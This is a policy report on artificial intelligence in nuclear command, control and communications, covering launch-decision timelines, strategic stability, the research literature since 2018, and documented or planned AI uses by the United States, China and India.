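# Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications: Strategic Stability, Arms Control and Proposed Limits

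## How does nuclear command and control work, and what is strategic stability?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, command posts and communications links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its nuclear forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All of them keep the working details of their NC3 secret. The United States has published much more than the others, so most writing on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons starts with the US system.

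The American system is large and old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 ground, space and airborne systems. These include infrared satellites, ground radars, undersea cables, ordinary telephones and two types of aircraft, the E-4B and the E-6B, from which commanders could direct nuclear forces if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, write that the system began with radar lines built in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers, grew through separate additions and last had a significant upgrade in the 1980s.

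One requirement, which American officials call "always/never", shapes all of nuclear command and control. Weapons must always be available when the President orders their use, whatever the conditions, and must never launch or detonate by accident or without that order. These two goals conflict. A lock that stops a rogue crew can also stop a loyal crew whose codes have not arrived, and a shortcut that gets an order through a damaged network also makes it easier to send a forged one.

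### Authority and the five functions

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the President's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations through established lines of command. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the apparatus that makes this possible. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, describes NC2 as the ways and NC3 as the means.

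In the United States, the President has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the formal rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024. According to a Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the President's order, though officers may question whether it is legal.

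American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. Force management covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces. Planning covers producing and revising the plans for using them. Situation monitoring covers gathering and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces, possible targets and events abroad. Decision-making covers review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons. Force direction covers carrying out the decision, which can mean launching weapons, halting an operation or disabling a weapon. Shanahan lists the five functions under NC2 and the Department of Defense lists them under NC3, but the difference is not substantive.

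The stakes differ by function. A program that predicts when a missile's guidance unit will need repair belongs to force management, and its errors waste money and reduce readiness. A program that rates the likelihood of an attack belongs to situation monitoring, and its errors could reach the President within minutes. Knowing only that a state uses AI "in NC3" is therefore not very informative. Cortino and Murphy also expect the functions to blur in a crisis, when leaders and operators have little time and conflicting reports.

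Other governments define NC3 differently. In China, the term refers mainly to software and applications for the technical systems of command and control (Su, Wan and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, 2025). A Chinese promise and an American promise about "NC3" could therefore cover different things. Command structures also vary. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) contrasts the vast Cold War networks of the United States and Russia, each under a single decision-maker, with China's simpler and newer one. India and Pakistan give the decision to collective bodies led by their prime ministers and keep their command hubs near the political centre. This tightens control but raises the worry that one well-placed strike could disable the system. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional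 forces, a form of what specialists call entanglement.

### From launch to retaliation

The Department of Defense has publicly outlined the warning procedure. In the first step, surveillance, sensors on the ground and in orbit detect and report an event. In the second, correlation, analysts and computers combine the reports with one another and with intelligence. In the third, warning, staff confirm the data with the sensor sites by voice. In the last, assessment, the head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian body, judges whether an attack on North America is in progress.

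To reach a confident assessment, staff look for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, because a single cause is unlikely to fool both. Flying geese or turbulence can fool a radar, as Scientific American has reported, and odd reflections of sunlight can fool an infrared detector. Single sources have produced false alarms, as in the Petrov incident of 1983, when a Soviet warning system showed American missiles that did not exist.

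If the assessment points to an attack, the President joins an emergency telephone or video conference with the defense secretary and the country's most senior officers, who set out the threat and the options. An aide stays nearby with the "football", a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. To order a strike, the President picks a plan, or asks for a new one if time allows, and proves his identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The order then goes to the crews, who check that it is genuine. In the old Minuteman II missile force, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the crew heard an alarm and a coded message over loudspeakers, verified the message and opened a locked steel safe; the launch sequence took less than five minutes.

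Timings for the whole chain come from outside analysts. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), written by a former missile launch officer, gives the fullest set in its reconstruction of the American response to a Russian ballistic missile. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) is the military command responsible for US nuclear forces.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
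| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot plume and sends the data to several command centres at once |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the President and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the President on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
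| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The President hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The President states a choice; the Pentagon's war room checks his identity |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, set targets, unlock missiles and transmit launch signals |
| 22–27 | Missiles leave their silos |
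| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch |

On this account, the President starts to hear options before any radar has detected the missiles. Data from the second, independent sensor on which the American rule relies arrive while he is deliberating. Blair adds that people also make mistakes further down the chain. He knew personally of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

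Estimates of the time left for the decision itself vary. Blair's schedule allows about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at under ten, including the time to absorb the information. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the President two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. The estimates differ partly because analysts count different things as deliberation, and partly because they are guessing how long assessment would take. None of these figures is official, and they provide weak support for an argument that depends on the difference between three minutes and eight.

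The deadline applies only to missiles in silos, which must launch before the incoming warheads land or risk destruction. In Blair's schedule, the submarines fire only afterwards, and bombers reach their targets eight to twelve hours after the first launch. A President who trusts the submarines to survive can wait, as the Congressional Research Service also observes.

Missiles fired from closer range leave much less time to respond. One from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in fifteen minutes, half the time of an intercontinental flight. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, estimates that in the extreme case a submarine missile on a low trajectory would take about ten. Between India and Pakistan, flights that short are close to normal. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated flight times as short as five minutes. The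 Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in under six. Radar of the kind India has imported could plot a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, according to Scientific American. On a five-minute flight, that leaves just over three minutes for everything else. American scientists once needed eight minutes just to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false.

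Cruise missiles shorten decision time further. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases in May 2025, and *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts such a missile's flight time to Pakistani territory at two to five minutes. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. Faster analysis may give a leader in Washington a few more useful minutes, but it can save little time in Islamabad, where the temptation is to shorten or skip the human part of the decision.

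### First strike, second strike and stability

A first strike opens a nuclear exchange, often to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A second strike is a state's retaliation after a first strike, and a state that can be sure of retaliating has a second-strike capability. Nuclear deterrence depends on this capability because an attacker that expects to be destroyed in return gains nothing by attacking.

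Launch on warning sits between the two. Under this posture, a state may fire after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads arrive. According to the National Security Archive, the option became feasible for the United States in the early 1960s, when a new radar network gave about fifteen minutes' notice, and warning satellites made it more robust in the early 1970s. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that it entered the official war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack", which Su and colleagues consider misleading because the missiles would be launched before anything had exploded. Outside analysts have used both terms for Russia's posture, and the United States says that China may be moving toward a similar one.

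Critics argue that the posture could turn a false alarm into a war, and point to several false warnings that the United States received during the Cold War. Its defenders reply that the President has the option to launch but is not obliged to, and that no sane adviser would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack if there had been no crisis beforehand. This is a fair reply when tensions are low, but it is weaker in a crisis, when an attack would not be a surprise.

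In the definition that Su and colleagues adopt, strategic stability consists of crisis stability and arms race stability. Crisis stability means there is no incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Arms race stability means there is no incentive to build up nuclear forces.

Suppose a state keeps 40 missiles on mobile launchers, and its generals believe a rival could find and destroy four of them. Thirty-six would survive an attack, so the generals lose little by waiting. Now the rival acquires better surveillance, and the generals come to believe it could destroy 36. If they wait and are attacked, they will have four missiles left, and missile defences may stop some of those. If they fire at once, they can use all 40. Firing first would still mean a terrible war, so they would do it only if they thought an attack very likely, but the fear of losing their missiles lowers how certain they would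 need to be. The rival can follow the same reasoning, so it has grounds to worry about a sudden launch and to move earlier itself. This danger can arise even if neither side wants war and the surveillance does not work, provided the generals believe that it works.

The threatened state has other options, which affect arms race stability. It can build more launchers, dig silos or spread its weapons across submarines and aircraft, but the rival may see this build-up as preparation for attack and respond. It can also adopt launch on warning, which reduces the pressure to fire first because the state plans to launch its missiles before an incoming strike can destroy them. However, its restraint then depends on its sensors being accurate.

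### Four technologies under one name

Much confusion in this debate comes from the word "AI", which writers apply to at least four technologies.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance. The same input always produces the same output, and engineers can trace why. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile warning has long used such software to identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. Rule-based software can mishandle events that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

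A machine-learning program that analyses sensor data derives its own criteria from examples. Deep learning, the most successful branch of machine learning, passes the data through networks of many layers and is good at classifying objects in images or recognising acoustic or electromagnetic signatures. How far the results can be trusted depends on the examples, and Su and colleagues point out that history offers very few nuclear crises from which a program could learn.

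Large language models (LLMs) learn from large amounts of text and generate text. An analyst might use one to summarise intelligence reports or draft options for a commander. In September 2025, Shanahan judged LLMs too brittle, skewed and opaque for analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He worried more about their use outside NC3, where a model's summary could end up in an assessment that later reaches a nuclear commander, without a label showing its source.

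An agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that acts through software tools. It can take a series of steps, such as searching databases, running programs and sending messages, without a person approving each one. Unlike a language model that only gives advice, an agent can do harm without anyone acting on what it says. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on what an advanced agent does will be much harder than directing it to a task.

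Some disagreements about AI in NC3 stem partly from differing definitions. Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Shanahan, in the same month, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based software as AI, while Shanahan is evidently thinking of newer methods. Definitions do not fully explain the disagreement, however, since Shanahan also quotes STRATCOM's commander telling the Senate in 2025 that the command will use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making".

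### In the loop and on the loop

An automated system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person tells it to. A silo missile, for example, cannot launch until a crew sends the signal. A system has a human on the loop if it acts by itself unless a person stops it. An example is an air defence battery that fires at incoming missiles while an operator watches, ready to override it.

If the person does nothing, whether from confusion, a broken communications link or death, a system with a human in the loop does not act, while a system with a human on the loop proceeds. In the terms of "always/never", the first favours "never" and the second "always". The Soviet Union faced this choice when it designed Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders.

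American policy uses the stricter phrase, "in the loop". The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end nuclear use. The meaning of "executing" is fairly clear, but "informing" could include every sensor, program and summary that shapes what the President hears in those first ten minutes. Governments have yet to agree which of these steps human control must cover.

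## Who has studied AI and nuclear stability since 2018, and with what methods?

Governments publish little about how they use AI in NC3, so researchers have mostly studied it from outside. The subject is older than the current wave of AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a book on arms and AI in 1987, and at about that time India warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command and control systems risked "becoming increasingly automated". Topychkanov (2020) describes both in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* but adds that the topic has drawn wide academic interest only recently. Much of the newer writing refers to a short report from RAND, an American research organisation.

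### The RAND workshops of 2017

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, looked ahead to 2040. Their main evidence came from three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017.

Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica. The organisers assumed that world politics was easier to predict than AI, so they began with four imagined futures and asked which uses of AI the nuclear states in each would want. In these futures, Russia gained a lead in strategic arms, China drew level with the United States and Russia, Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, and a collapsing North Korea lashed out at its neighbours.

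The San Francisco workshop had 19 participants: seven from AI, five from national security, three from both and four from neither. They split into groups to discuss whether AI could find the forces a state hides for retaliation. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on training neural networks to generate convincing fakes, thought that nearly all machine learning is open to deception, so a state could always hide its launchers by fooling the software.

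RAND then took these findings to 15 people in Arlington, Virginia, including officials from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. When asked how they would defeat an AI tracking system, they proposed attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI itself. They did not agree on the deception techniques, possibly because few of them knew the technical details.

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought the dangerous applications were too hard to build. They expected data to be scarce and decoys plentiful, and thought a computer would have to outperform people at almost everything before it could judge nuclear escalation better than they do. "Alarmists" wanted algorithms kept well away from nuclear decisions. Some had worked on earlier attempts to write such algorithms and were uneasy about how badly they performed. "Subversionists"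 concentrated on what an enemy could do to the AI, which could strengthen or weaken stability. A state that believes it can fool its rival's tracking software regains confidence in its hidden missiles. If it believes it can fool the rival's warning software, it may start to think that a first strike could succeed.

The report's most influential idea is that a tracking system can be destabilising merely because people believe it works. A system that nearly works may even be more dangerous than one that works. Workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely.

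Geist and Lohn also examined an AI that advises leaders on escalation but is not connected to the weapons. They expected that once AI could beat people at military war games, commanders would value its advice as highly as a human adviser's, perhaps without good reason. Some participants were sure that nobody would let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine getting used to it, and the split appeared to follow age. A proven adviser might reduce human error. A government could also share the program with its rival so that each side knew what the other would treat as escalation. The rival could then act just short of that threshold, however, or look for ways to trick the program.

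The workshops are a good source of arguments, but they don't reliably show how common each view is. RAND chose the participants, and Geist and Lohn suspected that the complacent view was underrepresented because the engineers who came probably cared more about AI safety than most of their colleagues.

### Which states would take the risk?

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) examined AI in command and control, uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons, and conventional autonomous systems from the perspective of the state adopting it. They argued that the more a state fears losing its second-strike capability, the more readily it will accept risky automation. A government that expects to lose its leaders and missiles in the first half-hour may decide that a machine that might malfunction is the smaller risk, while one sure that its submarines will survive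 has little to gain from it.

They wrote mainly about rule-based systems and doubted that cautious military bureaucracies would be early adopters of machine learning in nuclear operations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), by the first of the three, keeps the argument about second-strike capability and adds that trust in a new technology has a life cycle. Users first trust the technology more than it deserves, then often less, and with experience their trust may come to match its performance. The same application could therefore be dangerous in its early years and useful later. The RAND participants described a similar risky early period, but in Horowitz's account the main cause is human overconfidence.

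Horowitz also sets out the sceptical case. Armed forces test their equipment and want it to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, so many of the frightening scenarios depend on governments acting against their own interests. He accepts that a state that fears a decapitating strike might do so anyway. Researchers could test this by comparing what secure and insecure nuclear states adopt, but with only nine nuclear states, all secretive, they have too few cases to settle the question.

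James Johnson, a political scientist, has concentrated on unintended escalation, in a 2022 article on inadvertent escalation and in his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023). Inadvertent escalation happens when a state takes a deliberate action without realising that it crosses a rival's red line. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, a human error or a loss of control over forces. Better engineering may prevent some accidents, but it does much less to stop a government from misjudging its opponent.

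### Different countries, different fears

SIPRI set out to look beyond American experts. Between 2018 and 2019 it held workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York, and it published a volume of essays on each of three regions, drawing on 14 experts for the Euro-Atlantic, 13 for East Asia and eight for South Asia. More than 35 people from seven countries attended the East Asia workshop, in Beijing, according to the EastWest Institute's *Saalman and McConnell on Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Risk in Beijing*. Each essay gives its author's own view, and SIPRI did not ask the contributors to agree on a text.

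Western writers often discuss false alarms and cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly distrusted his computer's warning of an attack. They worry that the next officer will trust the machine. By contrast, many of the East Asian contributors to a volume of the same title edited by Saalman (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, valued machines because they might avoid human error and react faster. This view makes sense for a country that has weaker early warning and fears a disarming first strike. China fears that American precision weapons could destroy its command system, and even its arsenal, before it could respond. Saalman titled a 2018 article "Fear of false negatives", meaning the fear of missing a real attack. A state that fears this most can see AI in early warning as protection.

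Saalman also found that East Asian experts saw AI as an equaliser for weaker states but feared that stronger states would use it to extend their lead. More recent Chinese writing covers more topics. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, reports that China's strategic community still worries about entanglement across domains. He points to a government white paper of November 2025, the first of its kind with a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI. Yuan (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, cites Chinese articles on topics including the balance between offence and defence and generative AI in future wars.

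Russian analysts also fear American conventional and nuclear superiority. Geist and Lohn describe a fierce debate in Russia's military press over how vulnerable the country's forces are. They interpret Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone then known as Status-6, as a product of that anxiety. Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon, but Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant it as a last-ditch means of retaliation. Their interpretation is an American inference about Russian motives.

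India and Pakistan came to military AI later. Topychkanov's contributors did not think AI could cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, though most expected that introducing it into nuclear forces could affect stability. Indian scholars object to the label "South Asia" because it leaves out China, the threat that concerns India most. By March 2026 the emphasis had moved to conventional forces. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, sees the danger in faster weapons, shorter decision times and greater deniability, and considers the idea of machines starting wars a distraction.

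The European Leadership Network, a group of past and present European leaders, made the most direct comparison between states. It studied China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Because the literature was mostly American, the network commissioned annotated bibliographies on the other four states to fill the gaps. Su (2023) compiled the one on China, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. The bibliographers presented their findings at one workshop. At another, experts from all five states played two tabletop exercises in which they believed that an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools.

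Saltini (2023) reports in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* that all five states see value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support, and that all five stress human oversight. They adopt AI differently because their nuclear doctrines, military cultures, civil–military relations and ethical views differ. Their wider aims also vary. The United States wants to keep its technological lead, Russia links AI to its sovereignty and standing, and France wants strategic autonomy. All accept the phrase "human in the loop", but Saltini could not tell how far they mean the same thing by it.

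### From launch automation to language models

Much of the early research was about machines that might launch, carry or find nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues discussed automated launch procedures and uncrewed nuclear bombers. RAND worked through two cases, the hunt for mobile missiles and an AI adviser, so decision support was also studied from the start. It has since become the central topic, probably in part because governments began to promise that people would decide on nuclear use, which does not cover the software used to prepare the decision.

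Language models sped up the change. Saltini singled them out as an exceptional risk because they are opaque and produce errors that sound confident. Among other measures, she proposed a moratorium on putting high-risk models into NC3. She also noted that the public debate on generative AI in the armed forces did not specifically mention nuclear weapons, but she did not treat this as evidence for or against plans to use it in NC3. AI agents have received less attention so far.

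Researchers have also turned to AI outside nuclear systems. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Averting AI Armageddon* in February 2025. In that report, Jacob Stokes and colleagues treat the subject as a three-way rivalry among the United States, China and Russia. SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, cite it for the point that entanglement becomes more dangerous when both the attacker and the target believe AI has made a conventional operation more effective. Chernavskikh and Palayer divide the field into AI in NC3, AI in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and AI in non-nuclear military systems, and they focus on the last because it is relatively underexplored. They leave open whether AI creates new risks or only worsens old ones. That was still the main question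 when SIPRI gathered experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states in Stockholm in September 2025.

### What each method can establish

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a 2020 SIPRI report by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, drew on SIPRI workshops and a survey of open sources, and is still a standard reference. In the announcement, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Boulanin said that nuclear-armed states would certainly adopt the new AI, but that any answer about when, how and by whom "can only be speculative". In 2026 Horowitz judged that the evidence needed for an empirical assessment was still missing.

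Researchers have tried to work around this in several ways.

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Expert workshops | Which arguments informed people find plausible, and where they disagree | How common a view is, or how likely an event is |
| Interviews | How officials and officers describe their work and their worries | Whether the systems behave as described |
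| Open-source surveys | What states announce, buy and test in public | Whether a secret programme exists |
| War games | How people reason under pressure, and which options they overlook | How often real leaders would choose the same way |
| Survey experiments | Whether changing one detail of a scenario shifts people's answers | Whether leaders in a real crisis would respond alike |
| Model simulations | How a particular AI model behaves over many runs | How a command staff would use its output |

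War games suit this subject better than most because much of the theory concerns what one side believes about the other. The European Leadership Network wrote such beliefs into the scenarios of its exercises. But with only two exercises and one set of players, nobody can separate the effect of AI from the effect of the scripts. Survey experiments, which researchers have used to study threats of automated retaliation, make that separation possible, but the participants are usually members of the public rather than decision-makers. Simulations with language models are easy to repeat, but their results may not hold for the next model.

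Secrecy also distorts the open record more for some countries than for others. American systems dominate the literature, so an analyst can easily mistake the best-documented country for the most advanced or the most reckless. According to Topychkanov, researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid writing about nuclear use or security breaches in their own countries because this might expose weaknesses, so a lack of reported problems there is poor evidence of safety.

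The reports also share contributors and funders. Horowitz wrote a chapter for SIPRI's Euro-Atlantic volume. Fei Su worked on SIPRI's 2020 report, the European Leadership Network's Chinese bibliography and SIPRI's later work on governance. Topychkanov and Saltini both appear in the proceedings of a Pakistani conference that CISS (2025) published. The Carnegie Corporation of New York helped fund SIPRI's project, the 2019 paper by Horowitz and colleagues and SIPRI's 2025 study, while the US State Department funded the European study. These overlaps don't make the findings wrong, but they make agreement among the reports weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

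The rarity of nuclear crises is a harder problem to overcome than secrecy. It leaves AI programs with little to learn from and, as Geist and Lohn point out, limits human decision-makers too. It also limits scholars. The Petrov incident shows that a warning system can fail badly and that a person can catch the failure. But it involved no machine learning, and one officer's judgement on one night cannot show how often others would have done the same.

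## Where is AI already used in nuclear forces, and where is it planned?

The best-documented uses of AI in nuclear forces are far removed from launch decisions. American weapons laboratories use it for research and simulation, an Indian laboratory uses it in making missiles, and the US Air Force uses it to help maintain its bombers. The public evidence for its use in early warning and in advising leaders in a crisis consists mostly of stated plans, procurement contracts and inference.

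### What the SIPRI survey counted

Few researchers have mapped these uses country by country. Saalman (2026) did so for China, India and the United States in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, written for SIPRI. She used official documents for national policy where they existed, and relied mainly on technical journals, company material and news reports for weapons and equipment. She looked for the systems with the strongest potential for AI and asked what AI was thought to be improving in each, so a system's inclusion on her list does not mean that anyone has confirmed it uses AI.

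The survey covers both nuclear and "nuclear-related" systems but formally defines neither. Judging by the examples, nuclear systems include missiles, bombers, warheads and the laboratories behind them. Nuclear-related systems are mostly conventional equipment that could find, obstruct or attack another state's nuclear forces, such as drones, satellites and underwater vehicles. This second category is very broad. For India, Saalman includes an anti-drone system that could guard nuclear installations, as well as new semiconductor factories, because chips can go into computers that model nuclear explosions.

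The evidence for the entries also varies in strength. There is good evidence that India's missile laboratory uses AI to streamline production, because its director said so publicly in February 2025. By contrast, Saalman infers that the American B-2 bomber probably uses AI because the B-52 appears to and the two aircraft have similar needs. A few of her references do not match her claims. She writes that India's Rafale fighters, delivered by 2022, include a French AI accelerator for processing images, but one of the articles she cites describes an upgrade reported in November 2024, so it is unclear whether India's aircraft have it. She also cites an article from April 2022 as evidence that a Chinese satellite tracked an American aircraft carrier in May 2022.

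She found no explicit mention of AI in the Trident II, the missile carried by American submarines, and she notes that the guidance system of the Minuteman III, the American silo-based missile, does not learn or adapt. China's submarine-launched missiles do not feature in the Chinese discussions of AI that she read.

The United States publishes the most about AI and its nuclear forces, and Saalman ranks China a distant second. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among its nuclear capabilities, but most detail about Chinese NC3 still comes from analysts inside and outside the country. India discloses the least. Its defence ministry's July 2022 report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the subject with Saalman.

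### From the workshop to the President

The table lists the main functions roughly in order of how close their output comes to a launch decision, starting with the most distant. It describes what such programs do in general, whether or not any state is known to use them in its nuclear forces.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Distance from a launch decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile work and maintenance | Test results, inspection images, equipment readings | Simulations, predicted faults, repair schedules | Very far; errors show up over months as poor reliability or readiness |
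| Network defence | Records of traffic and activity on a network | Alerts about intruders, sometimes automatic blocking | Usually far, though a wrongly blocked link could delay a warning or an order |
| Planning and targeting | Data on targets, forces and routes | Draft plans, weapon assignments | Often far, since planners prepare most options in advance |
| Intelligence analysis | Satellite images, intercepted signals, reports | Labelled objects, tracks, summaries | Several human steps in peacetime, fewer in a crisis |
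| Early warning | Infrared and radar data | A detected launch, a predicted course, a level of confidence | Minutes |
| Decision support in a crisis | Warnings, intelligence, prepared plans | A summary or a ranked list of options | Immediately before the decision |

#### Stockpile work and maintenance

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for US nuclear warheads, released an AI strategy in March 2024. According to Saalman's summary, the agency wants AI to speed up simulation and design, help discover materials, and monitor the condition of the stockpile. In manufacturing, software would compare a component's inspection and test data with a simulation to help engineers certify the part. An error in this comparison could let a defective component into a warhead, but it could not make a President think that an attack was under way.

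Commercial language models entered the weapons laboratories at about the same time. According to Saalman, OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would provide its models to as many as 15,000 researchers across the American national laboratories. OpenAI and Microsoft also planned to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI said the nuclear part of the work would focus on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, with help from its researchers who hold security clearances. This is the clearest case in the survey of a commercial model in a nuclear weapons institution, but a research laboratory is not part of the chain that carries warnings and orders.

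Maintenance is a more mundane use. Drones collect data on the outer surface of B-52 bombers, which makes inspections quicker and safer. The F-35 fighter programme office has chosen software from the company C3 AI to predict problems and keep more aircraft ready to fly. One version of the F-35 can carry nuclear bombs, but the software serves the whole fleet and has no specifically nuclear purpose.

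This category also includes examples from China and India. The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, has published research on generative AI and on using deep learning to simulate debris clouds from very fast collisions. Indian officials speak mostly about civil nuclear plants, but the missile laboratory's statement covers the Agni and Prithvi families, both of which include nuclear-capable missiles. Saalman adds that the Indian navy is thought to be putting AI into the control and monitoring system of its next generation of warships, including nuclear vessels.

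#### Communications and network defence

Network defence is the most likely current use of machine learning inside American NC3. In an interview with the magazine War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp (2026) cited NC3 cybersecurity as their example of continuing progress. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* reports that the head of STRATCOM had earlier argued that AI and machine learning would bring strategic advantages to NC3, with a human still in the loop. Neither account names a program or explains what it may do without permission. Software that only alerts an engineer carries much less risk than software that can disconnect part of a network.

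Other evidence for AI in nuclear communications is weaker. Saalman reports potential for AI in several systems handled by the US Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, including a very low frequency radio receiver, terminals that connect with aircrews, and the equipment for presidential voice conferences, but this does not establish that any of them use it. Her list of AI applications on the B-52 also includes a communications unit that is hardened against electromagnetic pulses and combines a 5G network, cloud computing and a satellite link, but none of these features requires AI.

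In November 2020, China's Strategic Support Force, then the branch responsible for space and cyber operations, reportedly ordered an AI platform for "early warning" from a company called EverSec. The platform was meant to detect cyber threats, not missiles.

#### Intelligence and early warning

Several of the Chinese military's AI contracts in the survey are for remote sensing and satellite image analysis. Since 2015 the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation has worked on deep learning that recognises targets by combining data from several radars. The Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly tried to use AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which are harder to plot than ordinary ballistic missiles because they manoeuvre in flight. Such work would bring machine learning close to the warnings leaders receive, but the public reports do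 not show whether China's missile warning system uses it.

According to Saalman, China equipped the Jilin-1 Earth observation satellite in April 2022 with AI that identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. If "precision" has its technical meaning here, five of every hundred identifications were wrong. The figure does not measure how many real objects the software missed, which matters more for finding hidden missile launchers.

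US missile warning already uses rule-based software, and newer methods could enter it through Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll, then the nominee to lead STRATCOM, told senators that STRATCOM and US Space Command were working closely on Golden Dome's critical requirements, including those for integrated threat warning and attack assessment. A defence system has to track a missile before it can hit it, so machine learning in Golden Dome's sensors could also influence what the President hears about an attack. This is an inference, because Correll was describing shared requirements rather than an AI programme.

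#### Planning, targeting and decision support

STRATCOM's clearest public statement of its plans came in March 2025, when its commander, General Anthony Cotton, testified to the Senate. He promised to use AI to speed up human decisions, and asked for data scientists and for advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reads the testimony as a sign of growing momentum towards AI in NC3. His requests also suggest that the command still lacked some of the people and equipment it needed.

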